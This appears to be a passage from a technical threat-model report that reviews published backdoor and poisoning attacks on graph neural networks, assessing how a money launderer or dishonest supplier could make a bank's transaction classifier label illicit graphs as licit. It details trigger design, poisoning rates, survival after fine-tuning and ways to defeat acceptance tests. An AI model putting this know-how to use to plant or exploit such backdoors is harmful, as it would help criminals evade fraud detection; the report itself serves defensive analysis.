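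On Bitcoin, poisoning accounts for only 27 points of the 78% success rate, compared with 58 points on Twitter. Adding the trigger to graphs seen by an untampered model already brought the rate to 51%, because rewiring a small graph disrupts its predictions. The smaller gain on Bitcoin may be partly because a three-node trigger has at most three edges and probably occurs in many clean Bitcoin graphs. The best baseline for a success rate is therefore an untampered model's rate on the same triggered graphs, where the paper gives one.

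### Sheng and colleagues' four-node triggers

Sheng and colleagues tried to get a stronger effect from a smaller trigger. They used three public datasets of proteins and molecules, each with two classes, and trained on 90% of each. They altered 5% of the training graphs by putting a four-node trigger on the nodes that were best connected and closest to the rest of the graph.

The trigger also replaced the features of those four nodes. Four nodes have six possible edges between them, and at the densities of DD and Mutagenicity a random trigger would contain less than one edge on average. So the attack on those two datasets must have worked mainly by changing node features and removing existing edges, which an attacker who can only add edges could not do.

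With the basic trigger on a GIN, the attack's success rate ranged from 77% to 100%. The paper also reports best and average rates for the GIN and two other GNNs, GraphSAGE and the graph convolutional network (GCN).

| Dataset | Altered training graphs | Basic trigger, GIN | GIN, best / average | GraphSAGE, best / average | GCN, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | about 53 | 97.1% | 97.1% / 85.9% | 100% / 98.6% | 100% / 97.4% |
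| Mutagenicity | about 195 | 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Proteins-full | about 50 | 76.8% | 78.6% / 62.2% | 85.7% / 67.2% | 87.5% / 66.0% |

Some of these rates come from very few test graphs. Sheng and colleagues do not give the counts, but the DD rates match whole numbers of graphs out of 69, and the Proteins-full rates match whole numbers out of 56. If those are the totals, 97.1% is 67 of 69 graphs and 76.8% is 43 of 56. Chance alone would then give the Proteins-full figure a 95% interval from about 64% to 86%.

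The same arithmetic weakens their conclusion about where to put the trigger. On DD they report 97.1% for the most important nodes, 94.2% for random ones and 88.4% for the least important, or 67, 65 and 61 graphs, so the advantage over random placement is two graphs. On Twitter, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with 82% for random nodes and 68% for those with the most neighbours.

There is also no baseline showing how an untampered model classifies triggered graphs. The Mutagenicity result is probably too strong for this to matter much, but an average of 62% on Proteins-full is hard to interpret without that baseline.

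Sheng and colleagues' work supports the claim that altering about 50 training graphs can plant a backdoor in several kinds of GNN, but it is weaker evidence for any particular success rate.

Work since those two papers has changed what the attacker can do to each graph. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) adds the trigger as extra nodes and leaves the original graph intact. It plants several triggers at once, each with its own target class, and reports high success on five datasets and four GNNs. In the bank's case, a second trigger could make the model classify licit graphs as illicit. The paper's success rates are not comparable with the ones above, because it puts triggers into every test graph, including those already in the target class. With two equally large classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would score 50%.

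### When the attacker cannot change labels

A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class, which for the bank means licit graphs.

The toy model shows why this is harder. A licit graph with the trigger has $x = 1$ and $z = 1$, so its score $a + b$ is already positive when $b$ is zero. Training still raises $b$ a little, because a higher score lowers the loss further, but $x$ already predicts the label well enough without the trigger.

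The table gives an idea of how much weaker attacks become when the labels stay fixed. It shows three attacks on a graph attention network, tested on Pubmed, a citation network of medical papers. GTA is the attack by Xi and colleagues, and UGBA and DPGBA are later attacks whose triggers resemble the surrounding data. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports the figures with changed labels, and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* reports those with fixed labels. The two papers use different set-ups, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

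| Attack | Labels changed | Labels fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.1% | 42.1% |
| UGBA | 92.5% | 66.1% |
| DPGBA | 92.6% | 67.1% |

Altering more nodes did not make up for the loss. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* reports that, on a GCN, increasing the number of altered nodes from 100 to 300 raised success by less than one percentage point for each of four attacks. The paper's explanation is that the trigger has little influence on the trained model's predictions. On Cora, another citation network, trigger nodes made up only 12–42% of the nodes ranked among the three most influential for a prediction.

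The paper also derives an upper limit on the probability that an attack on node $v_i$ succeeds:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(v_i)=t\big) \;\le\; 2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\deg_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_t-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2}{2d\,S^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\deg_i$ the number of neighbours, $\gamma$ the trigger's share of the important nodes, $\mu_t$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ the average features of the target class and the node's own class, and $S$ the largest size a feature value can have. The limit rises with $\gamma$, as the explanation requires, but it is so loose that the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. In Pubmed, for example, a node has 500 features and an average of four or five neighbours. For such a node, the limit exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the average features of the two classes are almost as far apart as the feature values allow.

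BA-Logic, which the same paper proposed in March 2026, largely removes the disadvantage of fixed labels. It alters target-class nodes that an ordinary model finds hard to classify. In the toy model these have $x$ close to zero, so the model relies more on the trigger to fit their labels. BA-Logic also uses a substitute model to train the trigger to influence the prediction more than the node's real neighbours do. Its success rate was 95–100% across four datasets and three GNNs. With only 50 altered nodes, it was still about 96% on both Cora (where 50 nodes are 1.8% of the total) and Pubmed (0.3%). With 10, it was 62–65%.

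At least one older clean-label attack succeeded, however. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, used existing node features as the trigger and reported average success rates of 88–99% with 4% of the data poisoned. Their attacker can edit the features of nodes already in the graph, which BA-Logic's attacker cannot. Whether fixed labels are a serious obstacle therefore depends on what else the attacker can change.

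All these results are for single nodes, and there is much less evidence for whole graphs. In March 2025, *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* described backdoor research of this kind on whole graphs as still very limited. An earlier attack put random subgraphs into target-class graphs. The attack in this paper leaves the graphs' structure unchanged and uses nodes that occur naturally in the training set as the trigger.

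*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* also extends BA-Logic to whole graphs and reports success rates of 90–96% on three datasets. I would not rely on these figures for the bank. One dataset has only 188 graphs, and on another dataset, the backdoored model's accuracy is 62% in one table and 80% in a second. The extension also replaces nodes in the training graphs, although the paper's threat model rules out changing existing nodes.

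### When the attacker sees only part of the data

An attacker who uses a random trigger loses little by not seeing most of the data. Zhang and colleagues based the trigger's size on the average graph size, but otherwise generated the trigger without looking at the graphs. In Sheng and colleagues' attack, the attacker calculates the necessary averages from the 5% of graphs that the attack alters.

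Attacks that train their triggers depend more on access to the training data, and the experiments do not always impose the limits that the threat models state. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* assumes an attacker who sees a small part of the training data, but the method trains its substitute model on the training graph, which contains 80% of all nodes. The reported success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who sees, say, 5%.

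BA-Logic's threat model likewise gives the attacker only part of the training data, on the grounds that much of the data on a site such as Twitter is public. In the main experiments, the half of the nodes hidden from the attacker are the test nodes, so the attacker apparently sees everything the model trains on.

The bank could also ask, about any paper it relies on, whether the researchers designed the trigger using data that the supposed attacker would not have.

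### When the attacker does not know the model

An attacker loses little by not knowing the type of GNN. On the Twitter dataset, Zhang and colleagues' attack, which doesn't use the model's design, succeeded 82%, 81% and 84% of the time on three different GNNs. BA-Logic builds its trigger using a two-layer GCN, and the 95–100% success rates reported above include results on two other types of GNN. Models that sample only some neighbours were slightly more resistant, since the sample sometimes leaves out the trigger.

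Earlier attacks worked less well when the attacker did not know how the user would train the model. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* built GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on a GCN with ordinary labelled training and then tested them on GraphPrompt. GraphPrompt uses prompt learning, in which the user keeps a pre-trained encoder fixed and trains only a small addition to its input and a classifier. On Pubmed, the attacks' success rate fell from 88–93% on the graph attention network to 20–38% on GraphPrompt. Even those successes could be largely ordinary mistakes, because Pubmed has three classes and GraphPrompt classified only about 43% of clean nodes correctly.

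The attack proposed in that paper, CP-GBA (October 2025), closes most of this gap. It starts from typical subgraphs of the target class and optimises them with prompt learning. With changed labels, its success rate on four datasets was 92–96%, averaged over models trained in several ways. Zhang and colleagues' attack, adapted to single nodes, achieved 19–62% in the same comparison and is now used mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

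These prompt-learning tests used an encoder that nobody had tampered with. The backdoor came from the poisoned graph that the user adapted the encoder on. A bank that downloads a clean encoder can therefore still acquire a backdoor from data it buys to train the downstream classifier.

### Which assumptions fit which attacker

Most of these limits describe an outsider, not a supplier who controls the whole training set.

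| What the attacker can do | Supplier who controls all the data | Outsider who contributes some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Change labels | Yes | Only if contributors also provide the labels |
| Change existing nodes and edges | Yes | Usually only by adding new ones |
| Choose how many graphs to alter | Yes | No, it depends on what the trainer collects |
| See the training data | All of it | Their own contributions and anything public |
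| Know the model | Yes, if the supplier also trains it | Usually not |

A supplier can gain by altering more than 5% of the graphs, because Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more graphs were altered and when the trigger was larger or denser. But the need to pass the bank's acceptance test limits what the supplier can do. If the supplier also trains the model, it can also change the weights directly.

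Such a supplier might still choose a clean-label attack, which keeps the labels consistent with the data, if the bank or an auditor will see the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that changed labels often clash with the content of the data, which makes them easier to detect. For example, an investigator may question why an obviously illicit graph is marked "licit".

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an outsider attack, in which malicious users contribute graphs with false labels to a crowdsourced training set. The same could happen among banks that pool labelled cases, if one of them is dishonest.

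A money launderer usually has no say over labels, so they would need a clean-label attack, in which harmless transfers containing the trigger enter the training set and are correctly labeled "licit". *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* reasonably argues that outsiders can register new accounts and connect them to others much more easily than they can alter existing records. But the launderer also needs enough of these graphs to be selected for training. In a dataset as small as Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin set, 5% is 22 graphs, while in a set of 100,000 it is 5,000. BA-Logic's results with 50 nodes suggest that a small number can sometimes be enough, but they come from single-node tasks in which the attacker chose which nodes to alter.

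A dishonest labelling company could plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) tests this on single nodes, using features already present in the data as the trigger. It reports attack success rates of up to 97% with less than 5% of the data poisoned and no knowledge of how the victim trains the model.

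## What an attacker can do with access to the model itself

A supplier who delivers a finished classifier can set its weights directly and test the backdoor on the exact model the bank will run. Planting a backdoor is harder when the supplier delivers only a pre-trained encoder and the bank trains its own downstream classifier, because the backdoor has to work with a classifier that doesn't exist yet. Most research on attackers with access to the model deals with this harder case.

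### GTA's threat model

In Xi and colleagues' Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), the attacker changes the weights of a pre-trained encoder and publishes the result for others to use. The attacker keeps the architecture the same because a user could notice a change by checking the encoder against its specification.

The attacker also has a small labelled sample of data from the user's task, such as transaction graphs labelled licit or illicit in the bank's case. The attacker does not know which classifier the user will add or how the user will fine-tune the system. The user may train only the classifier (partial tuning) or the encoder as well (full tuning).

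Encoders often come with a classifier for the task their developer trained them on, and that classifier may become less accurate once an attacker alters the encoder. Xi and colleagues therefore let the attacker retrain the classifier before release, so that the published model still reaches its advertised accuracy. A bank that checked only that accuracy would not detect the tampering.

### Two losses on the encoder's vectors

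Without the user's classifier, the attacker cannot train the encoder to produce the label "licit". GTA instead controls the vectors that the encoder passes to the classifier. Let $E$ be the original encoder, $E_b$ the tampered one and $D$ the attacker's sample, which consists of target-class graphs $D_t$ and other graphs $D_o$. The attack uses two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{|D_o|\,|D_t|}\sum_{G \in D_o}\sum_{G' \in D_t} \big\lVert E_b(\tau(G)) - E_b(G')\big\rVert_2, \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D}\big\lVert E_b(G) - E(G)\big\rVert_2.$$

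The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when triggered graphs from other classes get vectors close to those of target-class graphs. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small when each clean graph gets nearly the same vector as from the original encoder.

Suppose the encoder describes each graph with two numbers. A typical licit graph gets (4, 1) and a typical illicit one gets (1, 5), so they are 5 apart. After the attack, the illicit graph still gets (1, 5) when clean but gets (4, 2) when it contains the trigger, which is only 1 away from the licit graph. One bank might train a classifier that labels a graph licit when the first number is larger than the second, and another bank might train one that does so when the first number is above 3. Both classifiers label the clean graphs correctly and the triggered graph as licit. The attack fails only if the classifier's boundary runs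 through the small gap between (4, 1) and (4, 2), for example if it labels a graph licit when the second number is below 1.5.

This is why the backdoor can work even if the attacker doesn't know the classifier. More generally, Xi and colleagues say the attack should work if the classifier gives similar outputs for graphs with similar vectors. They expect this to hold for most downstream classifiers, which are usually simple. A more complex classifier might give such graphs different outputs, but training it would take more labelled data than many users of pre-trained encoders have.

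In GTA, the attacker trains the trigger along with the encoder. The attacker keeps a small separate network that takes part of a graph and outputs the edges and features that replace it.

The training procedure as printed updates the encoder's weights using only the retention loss, which for whole graphs contains no trigger and is already zero for the original encoder. Following it literally would train the trigger and leave the encoder unchanged. Xi and colleagues clearly intend the weights to change, so they probably used the attack loss on the weights too. But their main results don't include how often an untampered encoder gives the target class for the same triggered graphs. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the attack's success comes from the tampering and how much from well-made triggers.

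### GTA's results on whole graphs

The most realistic experiment used a published encoder that other researchers had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database to predict the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical test. Xi and colleagues tampered with the encoder and transferred it to two smaller molecule datasets, AIDS and Toxicant, each with two classes. They used 40% of each dataset to fine-tune the encoder and classifier together and the rest for testing. The graph counts below are calculated from the dataset sizes.

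| Task | Attacker's share of the task data | Labelled graphs in that share | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.2% | 4 | 94.4% | 1.5 points |
| AIDS | 1% | 20 | 99.0% | 1.2 points |
| AIDS | 5% | 100 | 100% | 0.3 points |
| Toxicant | 0.2% | about 21 | 92.5% | 0.4 points |
| Toxicant | 1% | about 103 | 96.4% | 0.1 points |
| Toxicant | 5% | about 516 | 99.2% | 0.0 points |

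The attacker needs only 21 labelled graphs. Only 13% of the Toxicant graphs belong to the target class, so a random sample of that size would contain about three of them. Anyone who rules out this attack because the bank keeps its data private has to explain why nobody outside could obtain or assemble 21 labelled graphs like the bank's.

Tailoring the trigger to each graph matters most when the sample is small. With 0.2% of the Toxicant data, two simpler versions of the attack, which put the same trigger into every graph, succeeded 78–79% of the time.

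Xi and colleagues say they drew triggered graphs from the whole test set, which could include some already in the target class. On Toxicant, excluding those graphs would lower the 92.5% success rate by only about one percentage point. Xi and colleagues also targeted the smaller class, which makes their success rates more impressive because a model with low confidence usually predicts the larger class. The bank's "licit" class, by contrast, would normally be the larger one.

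They then replaced the default classifier, a single fully connected layer, with three other kinds. With 1% of the Toxicant data, GTA's success rate was 99.5% with naive Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest, compared with 96.4% for the default. This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the encoder probably stayed as delivered in these tests, since a random forest gives no gradient for adjusting it.

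They also conclude that widely reusable encoders are more vulnerable than ones trained from scratch on a single dataset. Their figures for GTA support this on AIDS but not on Toxicant. When the attacker had 1% of the Toxicant data, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an encoder trained from scratch on AIDS and 96.4% on the ChEMBL encoder.

### Encoders trained without labels

Developers often pre-train encoders on unlabelled graphs. In contrastive learning, for example, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to slightly altered copies of the same graph and different vectors to different graphs. A supplier who pre-trains an encoder on unlabelled graphs may not know what classes the user will have, and so has no target-class graphs to use in GTA's attack loss.

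Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, propose an attack for this case called CrossBA. The supplier controls the pre-training data, the architecture and the training method, but knows nothing about the user's data or how the user will adapt the encoder. The trigger $\Delta$ is three connected nodes, attached to one node of the graph. CrossBA uses the encoder's vector for the trigger itself as the target:

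$$\ell_{\text{bdk}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D}\Big[-\,\text{sim}\big(E_b(\tau(G)),\,E_b(\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\text{sim}\big(E_b(\tau(G)),\,E_b(G)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the pre-training data, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Minimising this loss pulls the vector of every triggered graph towards the trigger's vector and away from the vector the same graph would have without the trigger. As in GTA, a further loss keeps the vectors of clean graphs close to those from an untampered encoder.

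All triggered graphs therefore end up in one place and get whatever label the user's classifier gives to that place. Lyu and colleagues count this label as the target class. They tested the attack on users who adapt the encoder by prompt learning, which leaves its weights fixed. In one method, the prompt is a small graph that the user joins to every input. In another, it is a list of numbers that reweights the node vectors before readout. The attack's success rate was above 87% in all their settings, and accuracy was at most six points below a clean encoder's. On whole-graph tasks, the success rate was 91–100% when the pre-training and downstream data came from the same source but had different distributions.

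The accuracy comparison is noisy, though. In one setting the backdoored model was 16 points more accurate than the clean one, which is hard to attribute to the backdoor. The users in these tests have only a few labelled examples, so results can vary a lot between runs.

Lyu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the backdoor's loss after transfer. The bound falls as the prompt makes the user's graphs look more like the pre-training graphs to the encoder, which is also how a good prompt improves accuracy. This explains why prompts might help the backdoor transfer, but the bound cannot be used to predict a success rate because it includes constants that they do not calculate.

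CrossBA would be risky for a money launderer because, with only two classes, the bank's model could easily classify the triggered graphs as illicit. The attack would still be useful to someone who only wants the model to fail.

### Choosing the class after the user has built the model

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, November 2025) proposes GFM-BA, which is designed to let the attacker choose the class assigned to a node. The attacker takes the vectors the encoder produces for its pre-training graphs and selects several that are far apart, hoping they will fall into different classes downstream. The attacker then trains a trigger generator to move a node to any of these vectors. Once the user's system is running, the attacker tries a few triggers, checks the labels it returns, and keeps the trigger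 that produces the desired label.

The attack was tested on three graph foundation models and five datasets, with the downstream dataset left out of pre-training each time. The models assigned triggered nodes to one consistent class 93–100% of the time. When the attacker had to force a specified class, the attack succeeded 79–100% of the time.

The comparison with CrossBA on specified classes adds no evidence, because the figures for CrossBA are its other success rates divided by the number of classes. On Cora, which has seven classes, 100% becomes 14.29%. With the bank's two classes, it would become 50%.

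GFM-BA also differs from the other attacks in that it does not alter the encoder, which changes the threat model. Luo and colleagues write of attackers who inject a backdoor and release a compromised model, but their method freezes the encoder's weights and trains only the trigger generator. They describe this as using a backdoor already hidden in the encoder.

By this report's definitions, GFM-BA produces adversarial examples, because nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and its pre-training data, and for an open model anyone might have both. A bank that downloads an untouched encoder from an honest developer could still be attacked, and comparing the file with the developer's original would not reveal the attack. A threat model should therefore list GFM-BA under attacks by outsiders with white-box access to the encoder, even though the paper presents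 it as an attack by a supplier.

Its success also makes the missing baseline in GTA more important. If triggers alone can work this well on an untampered encoder, a high success rate on a tampered one is weak evidence that the tampering was necessary.

### Backdoors in prompts

A user can also get a prompt, the small part that adapts the encoder to the task, from someone else. That person may be unknown to the user even when the encoder comes from a trusted developer.

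*Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024) proposes TGPA, which puts the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the GNN's weights unchanged. The attacker first trains a clean prompt and a classifier to do the task accurately. The attacker then trains a trigger generator and alters the prompt so that the classifier assigns triggered graphs to the target class. A further step is meant to keep the backdoor working after the user fine-tunes the classifier on clean data.

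*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, October 2025) applied the idea to graphs whose nodes contain text. In the bank's case, the text could be the description attached to each payment. The main model attacked, GraphCLIP, has one encoder for graphs and one for text. It classifies a node by comparing the vector of the node's surrounding graph with the vectors of written class descriptions. The prompt is a list of numbers that the model adds to the features of every node.

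The DTGBA attack uses two triggers. A large language model slightly rewrites a node's text to suggest the target class, and the attacker connects that node to added nodes whose text comes from the same graph. With five labelled examples per class, the attack succeeded 86–98% of the time with three added nodes and 72–84% with one. With three added nodes, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

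Some of this success does not depend on a backdoor. Xue and colleagues trained a classifier on clean text and found that it assigned many rewritten texts to the target class, up to 39% on the Cora citation network and about 14% on CiteSeer, another citation network. Rewriting a payment description could likewise cause a model without a backdoor to make a wrong prediction.

They say users commonly download a foundation model from a trusted source and then get prompts from open platforms, but give no figures for how often people share graph prompts this way. A bank that trains its own prompt can leave a malicious prompt supplier out of its threat model.

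### Tampering with the text encoder and the data

*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) describes STAG, an attack that combines access to part of the model with access to the training data. The attacker supplies a text encoder with a built-in prompt and adds triggers to a public graph. The user then trains a graph encoder on that graph to give each node a vector close to the one the text encoder gives the node's text. The attacker cannot change labels or see the user's graph encoder, its training or how it makes predictions.

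The attack succeeded at least 92.4% of the time on three foundation models and four datasets. Accuracy was never more than 3.4 points below that of a clean model. The attacker prepared the triggers using a five-layer GCN as a substitute, while the victims used graph transformers with three or twelve layers. The tests were therefore consistent with the assumption that the attacker does not know the user's graph encoder.

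Lin and colleagues justify the setting by saying that a data contributor or a model provider could tamper with both the graph and the text encoder. Their own analysis shows that one kind of access is not enough. For GraphCLIP on Cora, the share of attacked nodes that ended up closer to the target class than to their true class was 6% with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger and 97% with both. The threat model should include STAG only if the same attacker could plausibly supply the bank's text encoder and also write to the graph the bank trains on.

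The attack may also require changing a large part of that graph. The default poisoning rate is 40%. If this means 40% of the training nodes, the attacker alters about 650 nodes on Cora and attaches an eight-node trigger to each, adding about 5,200 nodes to a graph of 2,708. Lin and colleagues report that the success rate is already high at 10% poisoning, which would still add about 1,300 nodes.

They also tested CrossBA and found an average success rate of only 42%, compared with more than 87% in the original experiments. The results are consistent because the attacker supplied the graph encoder in the original experiments, whereas here the user trains it. A supplier who controls the encoder the bank will use is in a much stronger position.

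### How far the backdoors survive fine-tuning

The toy model from the previous section, which gives a graph the score $ax + bz$, shows why fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor without removing the model's response to the trigger. Clean graphs have $z = 0$, so training on them never changes $b$, the weight for the trigger. But it can raise $a$, the weight for the graph's ordinary appearance. If $a$ grows larger than $b$, an illicit graph with the trigger gets a negative score and the backdoor stops working.

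The table collects the main results from experiments that differ in which part the user retrains and how much clean data the user has. For CrossBA and GFM-BA, the ranges cover two foundation models and three datasets that Luo and colleagues tested.

| Attack | What the user retrains | Labelled data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA on Toxicant, attacker has 1% of the data | Encoder and classifier | About 4,100 graphs | Not given | 96.4% |
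| CrossBA | Encoder | 5 nodes per class | 82–97% | 78–94% |
| GFM-BA | Encoder | 5 nodes per class | 98–100% | 96–99% |
| DTGBA on Cora | Prompt | 10 nodes per class | 92.9% | 55.7% |
| DTGBA on CiteSeer | Prompt | 10 nodes per class | 95.3% | 49.9% |

In the GTA test, the user trained on by far the most clean data, and trained the encoder as well as the classifier. This makes it the best evidence here that an attack on whole graphs can still work after the bank's own training. But without a success rate from before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the training weakened the attack, or how much more training would have stopped it.

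GFM-BA lost 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. Luo and colleagues credit a step that makes the trigger rely on weights that fine-tuning is unlikely to change. They estimate which weights these are by blending pre-training graphs as a stand-in for the user's data. While training the trigger generator, they randomly disturb the other weights so that the trigger does not depend on them.

The test was mild, however. CrossBA, which has no such protection, lost only 0.6 to 9.4 points, and on one dataset it lost less than GFM-BA. Five nodes per class on Cora is 35 labelled nodes, and a bank with thousands of labelled graphs could retrain the encoder much more thoroughly. In these tests, any consistent class also counted as a success, so the results don't show whether a launderer who needs the label "licit" would still get it after fine-tuning.

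Fine-tuning weakened DTGBA much more, although the user had only 70 labelled nodes on Cora. A likely reason is that the whole backdoor is in the prompt. The same few numbers are used for both clean and triggered nodes, so training on clean nodes changes all of them. Fine-tuning also raised the user's accuracy on Cora from 68.0% to 73.7%. Part of the remaining 55.7% attack success rate may come from the rewritten text, which can mislead a clean classifier too.

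Xue and colleagues also built a more persistent version of the attack, DTGBA++, by adding random noise to the prompt and randomly removing nodes and edges during training. With the strongest noise they tried, the attack still succeeded after fine-tuning 72.8% of the time on Cora and 89.5% on CiteSeer. The bank therefore cannot assume that a little fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a downloaded prompt, even though fine-tuning greatly weakened the basic attack.

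For STAG, the evidence covers only the user's initial training. The user trains the graph encoder from scratch, but on the poisoned graph and with the attacker's text encoder frozen. Lin and colleagues did not test what happens if the user later fine-tunes the model on clean data.

### What "no access to downstream data" means

Several of these papers say that the attacker knows little or nothing about the user's task, but the attacks need very different amounts of information.

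| Attack | What the attacker supplies or alters | What the attacker needs from the user's side | What the attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | The encoder's weights | A small labelled sample of the task | The classifier and the fine-tuning method |
| CrossBA | The encoder and its pre-training | Nothing, but the attacker cannot choose the class | The data, labels and prompt method |
| TGPA | The prompt | Enough task data to train a prompt and a classifier | How the user will change the classifier |
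| DTGBA | The prompt | The prompt method, labelled tuning data and texts of the nodes to classify | How the foundation model was pre-trained |
| GFM-BA | Only the trigger; the encoder is unchanged | Labels returned for trial triggers | The data and labels before the system is running |
| STAG | The text encoder and part of a public graph | The graph the user trains on, and which nodes are in the target class | The graph encoder, its training and how it makes predictions |

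Only CrossBA fully meets the condition, which it does by leaving the attacker no control over the label. But some of its tests take the pre-training and downstream data from the same dataset, so the tests that use different datasets or subject areas for the two stages are better evidence about a supplier who has never seen graphs like the bank's.

Luo and colleagues also say that their attacker has no downstream information, but this is true only until the attacker starts trying out triggers and learns from the results how the user's classifier divides up the encoder's vectors. The paper's examples are public rankings and online shops, where anyone can see how the system responds. A bank doesn't normally publish its labels, so a launderer would have to infer them from frozen accounts or blocked transfers, and each failed trial could draw attention.

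In STAG's threat model, the user assigns the labels privately, yet the method averages the text vectors of target-class nodes in the labelled training set. The attacker must therefore know or guess which nodes belong to the target class. Guessing is easy for research papers, whose abstracts usually reveal their subject, but much harder for transactions, because a payment description rarely reveals whether the money is illicit.

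Xue and colleagues state that their attacker has the user's labelled tuning data. They also tested an attacker without access to the data on which the user later applies the prompt. The attack still succeeded on 89% of attempts on the new data when the prompt was moved from Cora to CiteSeer, and on 87% in the other direction. The two datasets had to share classes, so the attacker still knew what labels the user wanted.

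For a bank that downloads an encoder and trains its own classifier, GTA is the most relevant of these attacks. It works on models that classify whole graphs, lets the attacker choose the label, and has worked with several kinds of classifier. The attacker mainly needs the labelled sample, which in the experiments always came from the same dataset as the user's data. Xi and colleagues did not test a substitute such as public Bitcoin records. The "attacker's knowledge" field of the bank's threat model should therefore state where a supplier could get labelled graphs like the bank's. A platform that trains models for several banks may already have them.

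## How the trigger gets into the graphs the model is used on

A backdoor has no effect until a graph containing the trigger reaches the model. The person who adds the trigger to the graph, such as the launderer in the bank's case, may not be the person who planted the backdoor. The threat model has to include what the launderer can do to the graphs the bank classifies.

### What "access to test data" can mean

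Some papers, such as the one by Sheng and colleagues, say only that the attacker can change test data. This can mean that the attacker submits their own graphs, alters other people's graphs, or alters the user's acceptance test.

To evade fraud or malware detection, an attacker only needs to put the trigger in their own graphs. A bank routinely collects a launderer's transactions, and a scanner routinely takes in a malware author's program, so neither attacker has to break into anything. Zhang and colleagues give "the attacker's own testing graphs" as their example of where the trigger goes.

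An attacker might alter their own graph for gain, or other people's graphs to harm them. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers both cases. Once the model is in use, the attacker in this paper has only an ordinary user's powers to create accounts, edit their own profiles and make links. In the paper's cryptocurrency example, a trigger account is chosen in advance, and a criminal gets an account labelled legitimate by using the same smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) that the trigger account uses. If the target class is "fraudulent", the criminal can instead copy the trigger account and link the copy to a victim's account, which may get the victim's funds frozen.

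An outsider can therefore add to someone else's graph without editing that person's records. Editing or deleting those records requires insider access or a break-in, so the threat model should list that ability separately.

Access to the acceptance test is a much stronger assumption. Zhang and colleagues expect a defender to notice a badly degraded model by running it on clean validation data. This check works only if the attacker cannot change that data. On the bank's 220 test graphs, half of them illicit, a useless model that classifies every graph as licit gets 110 right, or 50%, and misses the 70% pass mark. If the attacker can relabel 44 of the illicit graphs as licit, the same model gets 154 right, or 70%, and passes.

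The test is worthless if the attacker can alter it, so anyone who assumes this should state the assumption and explain how the attacker gained access. For example, the platform might supply the labelled test graphs along with the model, or a dishonest company might label both the training data and the bank's test data. An attacker's ability to send in triggered graphs does not imply that they can also alter the test.

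### What a success rate measures

The confusion arises partly because, in experiments, researchers take the clean and the triggered test graphs from the same held-out data. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger into every test graph outside the target class. In their whole-graph experiments, Xi and colleagues put triggers into a random 25% of the graphs available for testing.

Researchers add the trigger to many graphs to get a reliable average success rate, so the number of graphs they alter doesn't show how many an attacker must control. A launderer with one graph needs to alter only that one. The average helps estimate the launderer's chances. Zhang and colleagues measured a 78% success rate on Bitcoin. At that rate, a scheme that needs five graphs to pass would succeed about 29% of the time if the results are independent ($0.78^5 \approx 0.29$).

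When the inputs are nodes in one graph, triggering many at once can distort the measured success rate. Chen and colleagues varied the share of test nodes triggered at the same time. As the share grew, the success rate rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that nearby triggers can either reinforce or interfere with each other. In their own experiments, they therefore trigger the test nodes one at a time and record each result, which is closer to what a single attacker would do. This problem doesn't arise when the inputs are whole graphs, because the model classifies each one separately.

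### How far a change reaches in one large graph

In node classification, a trigger can also affect other people's nodes, but only those within as many steps of it as the GNN has layers. Suppose five transactions are linked in a chain, A–B–C–D–E, and each layer of a two-layer GNN adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own. Every node starts at 1. The attacker adds a transaction T, also starting at 1, and connects it to A.

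| Node | Steps from T | Value after two rounds, without T | Value after two rounds, with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

T affects A in the first round and B in the second. It would need a third layer to affect C, whatever weights the attacker chose. In a graph convolutional network, however, C would change after only two layers, because the network scales A's value by A's number of neighbours, which the new edge has increased. C is two steps from A, so it is safer to count steps from the existing node that the attacker connected to.

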